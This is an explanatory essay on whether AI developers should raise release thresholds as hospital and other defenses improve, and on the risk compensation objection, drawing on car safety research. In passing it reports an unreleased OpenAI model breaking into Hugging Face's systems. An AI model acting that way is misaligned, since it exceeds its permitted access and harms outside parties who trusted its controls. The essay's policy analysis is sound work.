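# Raising AI release thresholds as defenses improve, and the risk compensation objection

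## What release thresholds and risk compensation are

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for dangerous skills, especially skills that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. If a model scores too high on these tests, the company holds it back, limits who may use it, or adds protections before release. A release threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a company takes one of these steps.

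How dangerous a model's skill is depends partly on conditions outside the company. A model that finds flaws in hospital software can do less harm once hospitals have repaired those flaws, so some people conclude that release thresholds should rise as defenses improve. The risk compensation objection comes from research on accidents. People with better protection often take more risks, which offsets part of the protection's benefit, and perhaps all of it.

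### How a threshold works

Suppose a developer tests each new model by asking beginners to use it to break into a replica of a small hospital's computer network. The developer won't release a model to the public if the beginners succeed in more than 10 out of 100 tries. With the newest model, they succeed in 16. The developer can keep that model in-house or use a staged release, giving it to hospital security staff now and to the public some months later. It can also train the model to refuse such requests, filter its answers, and repeat the test. If the beginners then succeed in only 7 tries, the developer releases the model to the public.

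The rule in this invented case is a capability threshold, because it describes what a model can do. Real thresholds are looser. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A higher threshold applies to models that could replace the scarce specialists, perhaps numbering in the hundreds, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit to develop a new weapon.

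OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the Critical level for cybersecurity. Words like "significantly" and "sufficiently" leave much to judgment, and Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give much advance detail on which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. A threshold can therefore change in practice without anyone rewriting it.

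A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, whatever the model can do. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds, but think estimates of AI risk are still far too unreliable to decide releases. They advise companies to settle on an acceptable risk first, work out which capabilities would exceed it, and then judge each model mainly by its capabilities. They call capability an imperfect proxy for risk because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared.

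Risk can be measured as residual or marginal. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after all protections are applied. Marginal risk is the expected harm that one release adds beyond what attackers could already cause with other models and tools. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, the marginal risk of a release may be close to zero while the residual risk stays high.

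### Model safeguards and societal defenses

The refusals and the filter in the hospital case are model safeguards, protections that the developer puts on the model or on access to it. Anthropic's list of safeguards includes classifiers that guard against dangerous exchanges and access controls that exempt trusted users from those classifiers. Societal defenses, such as patched software, disease surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment, lie outside the model.

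*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinction, using a chain of events in which someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Safeguards act on development and spread. Adaptation, as the paper uses the term, takes both as given and acts on everything that comes after. The paper's example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages to the staff of a particular firm. The firm can hinder the attempt by making it hard to find out who works there and how to reach them. It can hinder the break-in by training its staff to recognize the messages. It can also limit what a successful thief gains by leaving misleading documents among the real ones on its servers.

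Now suppose that hospitals install updates that halve the success rate of any break-in. The newest model, with no refusals and no filter, still gets beginners into the old replica in 16 tries out of 100, but into a real hospital in only 8. The developer may then raise its threshold on the replica from 10 to 20, reasoning that a score of 20 is now as dangerous as a score of 10 used to be, and release the model as it stands. Instead of changing the model to meet the threshold, as it did by adding a filter, the developer changes the threshold and relies on updates at hospitals it does not run. Its limit on actual risk is still 10 successes per 100 attempts on real hospitals. A proposal to raise thresholds as defenses improve is in this sense a proposal about capability thresholds, which can rise without increasing the risk that the developer accepts on each attempt.

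Developers have tied thresholds to defenses before. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic justified strict safeguards at its weapons threshold partly because it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". If such an improvement came, that part of the justification would no longer apply.

If a developer raises a threshold and is wrong about the defenses, it matters a great deal how it released the model. When people use a model over the internet through a company's service, the model stays on computers that the company controls, so the company can tighten the filter, close an account or take the model down. In September 2026, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Withdrawing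 access does not undo what a user has already learned, but it prevents further help from the model.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behavior, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Bernardi and colleagues add that a small team with the weights can often remove the safeguards cheaply. Restricted releases of weights can also leak, as Meta's Llama model did one week after the company made it available to researchers on request. A developer can lower the threshold again for a model offered as a service, but that would not undo an open-weight release, so societal defenses have to hold against the released model for as long as copies exist.

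### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risks in response to better protection. Some writers call it the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety regulation. In a lecture to injury-prevention workers, James Hedlund described it as the idea that people "use up" the additional safety through riskier actions.

Face masks are an everyday example of risk compensation. In Paris in 2021, experimenters asked pedestrians for directions, sometimes wearing a mask, while an observer recorded how close each pedestrian came. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) estimated from more than 4,500 such encounters that people stood 1 to 4 centimeters closer to a masked stranger. In a virtual-reality experiment with 64 participants, masks reduced the preferred distance by 12 to 18%, with the largest reduction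 among those who thought the mask lowered the risk most. The results were then put into a model of contagion with deliberately pessimistic values. In that model, people were still safer with a mask even if it removed only half the risk and led them to come 15 centimeters closer.

The share of a protection's expected benefit that people lose by changing their behavior is the offset. Leonard Evans, a traffic safety researcher, gave a simple formula for it in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, a chapter of *Traffic Safety and the Driver* (1991):

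actual safety change = (1 + f) × expected safety change

The expected change is what engineers predict assuming nobody changes their behavior, and f measures how people actually react. The offset is f with its sign reversed. Suppose engineers expect a new guardrail to cut deaths by 10% among drivers who hit it. If deaths fall by only 7%, f is −0.3 and the offset is partial, at 30%. If deaths do not fall at all, the offset is full, at 100%. If they rise by 3%, it is more than full, at 130%. f can also be positive, when a measure makes people more careful and works better than the engineers predicted.

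Evans collected cases from all along this scale. In his experiment, drivers in a stationary car had to decide whether to cross in front of an oncoming one. Stronger acceleration gave them an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but they gave up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting tighter gaps, an offset of 74%. A study of 400 painted and 400 unpainted crosswalks falls at the bad end. Over five years, drivers hit pedestrians in the painted crosswalks at about twice the rate per person crossing. Evans thinks the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behavior did not justify. The collision counts are consistent with that explanation, but they don't measure what the pedestrians were thinking.

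He also found that drivers respond to changes they can feel while driving, such as better tires. He knew of no measurable response to a safety change that road users could not see.

### Risk homeostasis

A much stronger theory makes full offset the normal result. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, the psychologist Gerald Wilde (1982) argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the population's target level of risk, which is the amount of risk people are willing to accept in return for what they get from it. In *Accident Models* (2011), written for the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, he compares this target to the setting on a thermostat. Opening a window cools the room for a while, but the heating brings the temperature back, and only a new setting changes the average.

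Wilde imagines a cigarette that is half as deadly as current ones but otherwise identical. He predicts that smokers who care about their health as much as before will smoke twice as many, fewer of them will quit, and more non-smokers will start. Deaths from smoking will therefore rise, but people will give up some other unhealthy habit to offset the extra risk, so total deaths from lifestyle will stay about the same. He concludes that engineering and training cannot lower the accident rate per hour or per head, but that measures that change how much risk people want can. He thinks rewards for accident-free work are the most promising of these measures.

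Part of his evidence comes from Sweden and Iceland, which switched from driving on the left to the right. Serious accidents fell sharply, then returned to their earlier trend once drivers learned the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. This is good evidence that people adjust to the danger they perceive. But it does little to show that they aim for a fixed level of risk, since we would expect the same pattern if their behavior only shifted somewhat.

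Evans rejected the theory outright. Most of the reactions he had collected did not fully offset the changes that prompted them, and American road deaths per mile were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Wilde answers that the theory concerns risk per hour or per head, not per mile, and that he sees no downward trend per head once one allows for periods of high unemployment. Evans replied that no reasonable conversion from miles to hours could account for so large a drop. He added that the danger jumps every time a driver enters an intersection, which is hard to reconcile with a constant risk per unit of time.

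Other researchers took intermediate positions. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, reported support for Wilde from a simulator study in which drivers overcompensated on particular kinds of behavior. But a simulated crash injures nobody, and overcompensating on one behavior is not the same as returning to a fixed accident rate. Adams, in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, found the theory plausible but untestable, because nobody can measure a target level of risk.

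For drivers, then, the weaker claim is much better supported than Wilde's thermostat theory. But an AI developer with a risk threshold, unlike a driver, has written its target down. If its policy is to raise its capability threshold after every improvement in defenses until risk returns to the accepted level, it behaves like Wilde's thermostat. The theory's failure among drivers would not be evidence against applying it to such a developer.

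### What happens to total risk

Even a developer that keeps to its limit controls only the risk of each attempt. The total risk also depends on exposure, which is the amount of dangerous activity that the protection must handle. Here, that means the amount of risky capability available to possible attackers. Suppose 1,000 beginners a year try to break into hospitals with a model right at the old limit, and 100 of them succeed. The software updates alone would reduce that to 50. The developer then raises its threshold and releases the newest model, which succeeds in 8 out of 100 attempts against the updated hospitals. If the number of attempts stays the same, there are 80 break-ins, and hospitals keep some of the benefit of the updates. If the better tool tempts another 250 people to try, there are 100 break-ins again. If it tempts 500 instead, there are 120, more than before the updates.

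A driver who speeds up because of better brakes risks being hurt in a crash. In the hospital case, the developer makes the decision, strangers carry out the attacks, and the hospitals and their patients bear most of the harm, so the fear of getting hurt restrains people less. None of this shows which of the three figures is realistic, so it remains an open question whether total risk falls, stays level or rises when developers release more capable models because defenses have improved.

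## The case for letting thresholds rise with defenses

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that Anthropic's first version of the policy defined capability levels, and safeguards for each level, that would keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level". If a capability threshold stands in for a limit on risk, it should move when the relation between capability and risk changes, as it does when defenses improve.

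### From a fixed limit to a moving threshold

Koessler and colleagues advise companies to derive capability thresholds from a limit on risk. To do this, a company needs a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's skills to the harm. For a biological attack, the steps might be that a terrorist group thinks of a weapon, develops it and uses it. The company sets the threshold at the level of skill where the estimated risk would exceed the limit. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. They warned that this can make thresholds "overly restrictive", since attackers may have no access to the model, or society may be building up its defenses.

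Society's defenses can hinder an attempt, make it less likely to succeed or limit the damage, as in the phishing example. Bernardi and colleagues call these three kinds of measure avoidance, defense and remedy, and count the threat of punishment as avoidance too. Against cyberattacks on power or water systems, they suggest international justice agreements as avoidance, networks for sharing information about threats as defense, and spare capacity and rapid repair plans as remedy. In simplified form, each type of measure acts on one part of a product:

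expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose the developer in the hospital case limits total harm to $200 million a year. With a model at the old threshold, 1,000 beginners a year try to break in, 10% succeed, and each break-in costs $2 million, so harm is at the limit. Then better policing deters 200 of the beginners, software updates cut the success rate to 5%, and better backups reduce the damage from each break-in to $1.5 million. Expected harm falls to $60 million a year.

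The developer could now release a model that succeeds in almost 17% of attempts on the updated hospitals and still be within its limit. The same model would succeed in about 33% of attempts on the old replica, which lacks the updates, and the threshold used to be 10%.

But 33 is right only if a better model changes nothing except the success rate. If the model also attracts more people, so that 1,200 try, the threshold consistent with the limit is 22. If, in addition, the updates work less well against the better model and reduce its success rate by a fifth instead of a half, the threshold is 14, and most of the increase is gone. With 2,000 attempts and the same weaker updates, it would be 8, which is lower than before any of the defenses improved. A developer that measures defenses against today's models and assumes they will work equally well against the next one may set its threshold too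 high.

Nobody can estimate these numbers with much confidence for the attacks that worry AI companies most. Koessler and colleagues point out that past incidents provide little data, and that estimates are especially poor for rare, extreme events. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on society's weak points and on who might want to exploit them. Koessler and colleagues accept that a company might leave a threshold unchanged because it distrusts the estimate. Their method gives companies good reason to take defenses into account, but not to raise a threshold automatically by formula.

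A risk limit is a maximum, and a company can operate below it. British nuclear regulators treat the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries have two limits like these. Between them, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Under such a rule, an AI developer could justify a higher threshold only by showing both that hospitals had become safer and that keeping the old threshold was a very large burden.

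### What a fixed threshold costs

Restricting a model prevents some of the good that people would have done with it. Bernardi and colleagues call restrictions on capabilities "blunt instruments". If a developer removes a model's knowledge of virology, the model may be less useful to a bioterrorist, but also to students and to scientists who fight disease. Restrictions can also block defensive work. In September 2026 OpenAI limited access to the cyber abilities of Astra, which it had by then placed at its Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that this would prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their own vulnerabilities.

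A company can avoid much of this loss without raising its threshold for the public. It can check who its users are and give the full model to virologists and security teams and a restricted one to everyone else. This works well for a few hundred known laboratories, but less well for thousands of small hospitals and schools, which need help with security and may never apply for special access. So the argument from lost benefits is strongest when the people who would benefit are numerous and hard to vet.

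Nobody has a good way to weigh those benefits against the risk. Shipping regulators once looked to aviation to decide how much benefit should justify one expected death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues note that revenue would miss many of the benefits of AI, such as fundamental scientific advances. They would allow a higher risk limit for an activity with greater benefits, but that is a separate decision from raising a capability threshold under an unchanged limit. A company that does both at once should say so, because only raising the capability threshold can leave the risk unchanged.

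### The spread of capabilities

Other developers will often reach the same capability soon, whatever one company does. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, according to an estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. If governments enforced a threshold at a fixed level of capability, it would cover more and more small developers and might one day cover private citizens. Bernardi and colleagues think this would be impractical and undesirable.

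Capabilities spread, so withholding a model delays the danger without removing it. That is a good reason to build defenses quickly, but a weaker reason to raise a threshold. A company that raises its threshold because a rival has published an equally capable model is responding to increased danger rather than to improved defenses.

Companies may also justify their releases by pointing to one another. Koessler and colleagues recommend that for existing dangers such as cyberattacks, risk limits should usually apply to the increase in risk that AI causes. Measuring that increase requires choosing a baseline. If each company's baseline includes the models it expects competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Two companies could each release a model that neither would have released alone, and each would be right that its own release added little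 risk.

### Paying for defenses

Raising thresholds when defenses improve might also encourage companies to pay for the improvements. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that when regulators set a risk limit and let companies choose how to meet it, companies have a reason to look for cheaper and more effective safety measures. An AI company that wanted to release a stronger model could then pay for hospital updates, just as it might now pay for a better filter. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already lists contributing to better cyberdefense tools and policies among its guidelines for models at the High level, but doing so doesn't earn the company a higher threshold.

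However, a developer that pays for better defenses also benefits everyone else, including its competitors. Suppose the hospital updates cost $50 million, and each of five developers would earn an extra $20 million from the stronger models it could then release. Together they would gain $100 million, but none of them would pay for the updates alone. They would have to share the cost, or a government would have to collect it from them.

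Exaggerating the strength of existing defenses would be easier than improving them. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk limits give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and that the uncertainty in the estimates makes this easy. They suggest using more outside assessors and giving each only part of the problem. For a biological attack, separate assessors could estimate how much a model helps with having the idea, acquiring the materials, growing the agent, preparing it and releasing it. A company would then find it harder to influence the final figure. The same method would suit estimates of defenses, since different people know about hospital software, police work and backup systems.

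### When defenses weaken

The reasoning for raising a threshold when defenses improve also supports lowering it when they get worse. Suppose the hospital developer has raised its threshold on the old replica to 33 and released a model at that level, and attackers then find a way around the software updates. The same model now succeeds in 33% of attempts on real hospitals instead of 17%, and expected harm doubles to $400 million. To get back to its limit, the developer has to lower the threshold to about 17 and either withdraw the model or add safeguards.

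Defenses can weaken because budgets fall, equipment expires or hospitals stop installing updates. Attackers can also get ahead. After the first computer worms appeared, teenagers could bring down leading shopping websites, and it took years of better browsers, testing and patching to contain the problem. A developer following the rule then would have had to become stricter.

If a rival releases a dangerous model that attackers can use, total risk goes up, so a developer that limits total risk has reason to be stricter, while one that limits marginal risk has reason to be more lenient because another release now adds less risk. The lenient response is reasonable if attackers would simply switch to the rival's model, since withholding an equivalent one then achieves little. But withholding the second model still reduces harm if it would be easier to use or would attract people who wouldn't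 bother with the first.

Companies have a commercial reason to raise thresholds promptly and lower them slowly, since raising a threshold lets them release new products and lowering it can force them to take a product away from paying customers. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies should fix their risk limits in advance, because afterward they have strong incentives to decide that the risk was acceptable. For the same reason, companies should set the conditions for lowering a threshold in advance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union, contains a step that would help. When OpenAI accepts a model's risk, it records why, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold". The failure of a defense could be one of those conditions, although OpenAI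 doesn't mention it as an example. Such a record wouldn't help with open-weight models, because a company can't recall them after release.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Some critics doubt that restricting access should be the main protection. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this case in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had written that AI might justify "extraordinary" rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, which they define as the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it.

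The essay compares AI with nuclear weapons. Controls on nuclear weapons have been enormously expensive, but they were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent. Its basic techniques are widely known, and the essay estimates that publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. To keep dangerous capabilities out of reach for longer, a government would need to control open-weight models, and eventually access to capable models over the internet too. A single discovery that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls, and the damage would be greater if society had relied on them and neglected its other defenses.

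Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical example is software that searches for security flaws automatically. Some of these programs bombard other software with unusual inputs to see what breaks. For years they have found flaws on a scale that no human could match, and anyone can download the programs. Kapoor and Narayanan say that defenders still gained the advantage, since they had the same tools, better access to the systems they were testing, and most of the funding. This shows that society can cope with a powerful attacking tool without restricting it. But the older programs only found flaws, and an attacker still had to know how to exploit them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them with nobody guiding each step, so the experience with the older programs may not apply to it.

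Kapoor and Narayanan largely concede the obvious objection to relying on resilience, which is that it takes time to build. They expect the transition to be rough. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and they call the help that Anthropic and OpenAI have offered defenders so far important but insufficient. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. They say the work has gone slowly because resilience requires many agencies to pass laws, find money and coordinate, and they think the United States government is bad at all of these. Restricting a handful of companies is easier, because the president can do it alone.

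Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the government's failings is hard to reconcile with relaxing restrictions now. If hospitals will be poorly defended for years, a company that raises its threshold today is counting on protection that doesn't exist yet. But Kapoor and Narayanan are arguing against government controls, not proposing that companies raise their thresholds, and they would want the same investment in defenses wherever companies set them. Bernardi and colleagues, who favor adaptation just as strongly, present it as a complement to restrictions rather than a replacement. A threshold that rises only after defenses have improved would fit both views fairly well, since protection would depend mostly on restrictions at first and less on them later.

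### What company frameworks allow

The industry's shared commitments don't prevent a company from adopting such a rule. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They could define these by what a model can do, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context in which people would use the model, or other relevant factors. Society's defenses could count as part of the context.

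Neither Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* nor OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* provides for raising a threshold because societal defenses have improved. Both companies have rules for responding to outside developments, but these mostly concern what other AI developers do.

Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, therefore lets the company consider marginal risk. If Anthropic concludes that the AI industry as a whole is creating high risk, but wants to go ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those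 of competitors and how much the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the decision needs approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, as well as from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

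Anthropic has also committed to being stricter when its competitors are behind or careful. If it has a model that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their safety or wait until it can.

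Anthropic has changed its thresholds before, but it cited reasons other than better defenses. In 2024 it downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own to a "checkpoint" that leads to further testing. It had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for the stricter safeguards. In May 2026 it revised a threshold for biological and chemical weapons to fit the threat more closely.

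Defenses could still influence Anthropic's decisions less visibly, without changing the wording of its threshold. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models, which covers any factor it considers material. For weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make users significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Better outside defenses could strengthen that argument, and Anthropic could then release a model with weaker safeguards than it would otherwise have needed.

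OpenAI's April 2025 framework may let the company account for better defenses at an earlier stage, when it decides which dangers to track. To be tracked, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Net new means that nobody could currently cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, without advanced AI.

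Better defenses could affect two of these criteria, in opposite directions. If society learned to repair a slow-moving harm, that harm would no longer be impossible to remedy, and OpenAI could stop tracking it. Immediate harm would still qualify, even if people could repair it later. If better defenses stopped attackers who use ordinary tools but not those who use advanced AI, the remaining danger would more clearly count as new. Both changes bear on whether OpenAI tracks a danger, and neither would raise the threshold.

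In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Its stated reason was that the danger did not fit the framework's criteria, including the definition of severe harm. OpenAI also said that many of the problems required solutions "at a systemic or societal level", which could be read as leaving the job to society's defenses, but it did not claim that voters had become harder to mislead.

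Some of OpenAI's thresholds refer to the state of society's defenses. OpenAI explains its Critical level for biology partly by noting that society has few safeguards against a new and highly dangerous agent, and it explains its High level for cybersecurity by the danger of upsetting the current balance between attack and defense. If defenses improved, part of this explanation would be out of date, but OpenAI has not said that it would then change the thresholds.

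The closest thing to a rule for relaxing protection applies when another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires for its own models. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. This clause covers safeguards, not thresholds, and it applies when the world has become more dangerous. But a company that wanted to raise its thresholds as defenses improved could use most of the same conditions.

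Letting thresholds rise with defenses would also require a clear risk limit to hold constant, and OpenAI doesn't publish one. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized as "super vague". The *Frontier Governance Framework* is more specific about severity. It covers the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths, or at least $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it gives no maximum acceptable probability for such an incident. Without that figure, outsiders can't check whether a higher threshold has left the risk unchanged.

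OpenAI is now revising the framework, as it told reporters in August 2026 after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The plans it has described so far concern the monitoring, alignment and security of its own models. In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was also working on rules for written safety arguments that developers would have to produce before they continue training their most advanced models. It has not said whether the new framework will take account of how well hospitals, governments and others can defend themselves.

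## Car safety rules, anti-lock brakes and stock-car racing

The Peltzman effect is named after Sam Peltzman, who studied safety rules for American cars. In the mid to late 1960s, according to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), the federal government required cars to have padded dashboards, dual brakes, a belt for every occupant, windshields that were harder to break through, and steering columns that absorbed some of the force of a crash. Engineers expected these devices to save many lives, but Peltzman concluded in 1975 that they had not reduced road deaths at all. His study is the best-known evidence that people can cancel the whole benefit of a protection by taking more risks, so anyone who predicts the same for AI and better defenses is partly relying on it.

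### Peltzman's projection

Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices. The studies assumed that the devices would not change how people drove.

To test this, Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, using equations based on how the rate had varied with economic conditions and other factors. If the engineers were right, the actual rate should have been about a sixth below his estimate. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalled that his research assistant compared the two rates and "couldn't find any benefit".

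Peltzman's comparison of different years implied that the rules had saved some people inside cars, but that more pedestrians had died and there had been more nonfatal accidents. According to the Fraser Institute's account, more motorcyclists died too. Peltzman's explanation was that drivers who were less likely to die in a crash drove more aggressively, so they crashed more often but with less harm to themselves, while pedestrians had no added protection. However, this pattern did not appear when he compared different parts of the country at the same time. In the interview, he instead said that the number of drivers killed had not changed.

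Peltzman's 1975 summary gives two reasons for the missing benefit. One is risk compensation, and the other is that he thought people would have demanded safer cars even without the rules. If half of buyers would have paid for seat belts anyway, a law requiring belts deserves credit only for the other half, even if nobody drives differently. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, an economics textbook chapter that quotes the summary, attributes the offset to aggressive driving alone, which makes the study look like stronger evidence about behavior than it is. Peltzman's companion study for the American Enterprise Institute, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), reached a milder conclusion about drivers, that the evidence was broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

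### Why a driver might offset everything

Peltzman saw the typical driver as choosing between safety and what he called "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and the like. A driver in a safer car gives up less safety for each extra bit of speed, and so would tend to drive more intensely, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, traces the idea to Lester Lave and W. E. Weber in 1970 and credits Peltzman with thinking it through more fully.

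LibreTexts turns the idea into a small model. The car determines how much intensity the driver gets for a given risk of an accident:

driving intensity = safety features × accident risk

The driver likes intensity and dislikes accidents. In the simplest case, the driver's satisfaction is

satisfaction = (1 − accident risk) × driving intensity

When safety features are set at 1, the driver gets the most satisfaction, 0.25, at an intensity of 0.5 and an accident risk of 50%. (The chapter uses unrealistically high risks to make its graphs readable.) If safety features double to 2, an engineer who assumes that intensity will stay at 0.5 expects the risk to fall to 25%. Satisfaction would then be 0.375, but the driver can raise it to 0.5 by increasing intensity to 1, which returns the risk to 50%.

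If we use the first equation to replace intensity in the second, satisfaction becomes safety features × accident risk × (1 − accident risk). This is largest at a risk of 50%, however safe the car is, so the driver always fully offsets added safety features and always ends up better off.

But full offset follows from this particular formula for satisfaction. A driver with different preferences might take some of the improvement as extra speed and some as extra safety. LibreTexts makes the same point and concludes that only data can show how large the offset is.

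The chapter tries to persuade doubters that drivers respond to risk at all by repeating the economist Armen Alchian's suggestion that mounting a spear on every steering wheel, pointed at the driver's heart, would greatly reduce tailgating. Leonard Evans, the traffic researcher who rejected Wilde's thermostat theory, uses a similar example in *Traffic Safety and the Driver*, a car packed with dynamite that explodes at the smallest impact. He agrees that people would drive it with unusual care, but only because death would have become a real possibility instead of a distant, abstract one. Alchian's spear is therefore poor evidence that drivers will notice a stronger windshield, though it is good evidence that they care about dying.

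### The critics

Peltzman's conclusion depends on his forecast of deaths without the rules. If his equations predicted 100 deaths and 100 people died, the comparison would show that the rules saved no lives. But if 120 people would actually have died without the rules, the rules saved 20 lives.

In Joksch and Peltzman (1976), *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, an exchange in a journal of accident research, H. C. Joksch rebuilt Peltzman's equations and found them unstable, which he thought made them useless for prediction. He argued that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily, that some were correlated with one another, and that he had left out important factors. Peltzman's results over time disagreed with his comparisons across places on important points, and his claims about young drivers didn't fit their accident record. Joksch also built a mock model of pedestrian deaths to show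 how easily people can misuse this kind of trend analysis.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, disputed the finding about people outside cars. Peltzman had used broad totals, which can mislead. If motorcycling becomes more popular, for example, more motorcyclists will die, however carefully everyone else drives. Robertson adjusted the model to account for how many cars and motorcycles were involved, and removed some stand-in measures he considered distorting. With these changes, the model indicated that the rules had reduced deaths. He found that the rules had no effect on pedestrian deaths.

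Economists who repeated Peltzman's analysis in the 1980s mostly found a much smaller offset than he had. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting in their figures over time, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. But a few years later, Garbacz analyzed data on seat belt use and agreed with Peltzman. The method is probably too fragile to settle the question if the same researcher can reach opposite conclusions with it.

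Peltzman more or less agrees about his own version. In the interview he called it "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate to redo it if she handed it in as a term paper today. He defended the question and the theory, and said his critics disputed only the size of the effect. That isn't quite right, because Robertson had also concluded that the evidence did not support the theory of driver behavior.

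Some economists still see signs of a large offset in the national totals. According to a LibreTexts chapter, 36,254 people died on American roads in 1994 and 36,650 in 2018, although deaths per mile fell by about 30% between 1994 and 2017. The chapter's argument is that cars had become so much safer that the rate should have fallen further, and that offsetting behavior accounts for the difference. But the chapter doesn't include an estimate of how far the rate should have fallen, and it lists phone use as a suspected cause of the recent increase. A simpler explanation for the flat total is that Americans drove many more miles.

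### Seat belt laws

Laws requiring people to wear seat belts allow a better test, because American states adopted them at different times. New York's came first, in December 1984, and by the end of 1997 every state except New Hampshire had one. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They also had data on how many people actually wore belts, mostly from observers the states posted at intersections to look into passing cars.

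They counted deaths inside and outside cars separately. A seat belt can't directly affect a pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist. If belts make drivers careless, more of these people should die as belt use rises.

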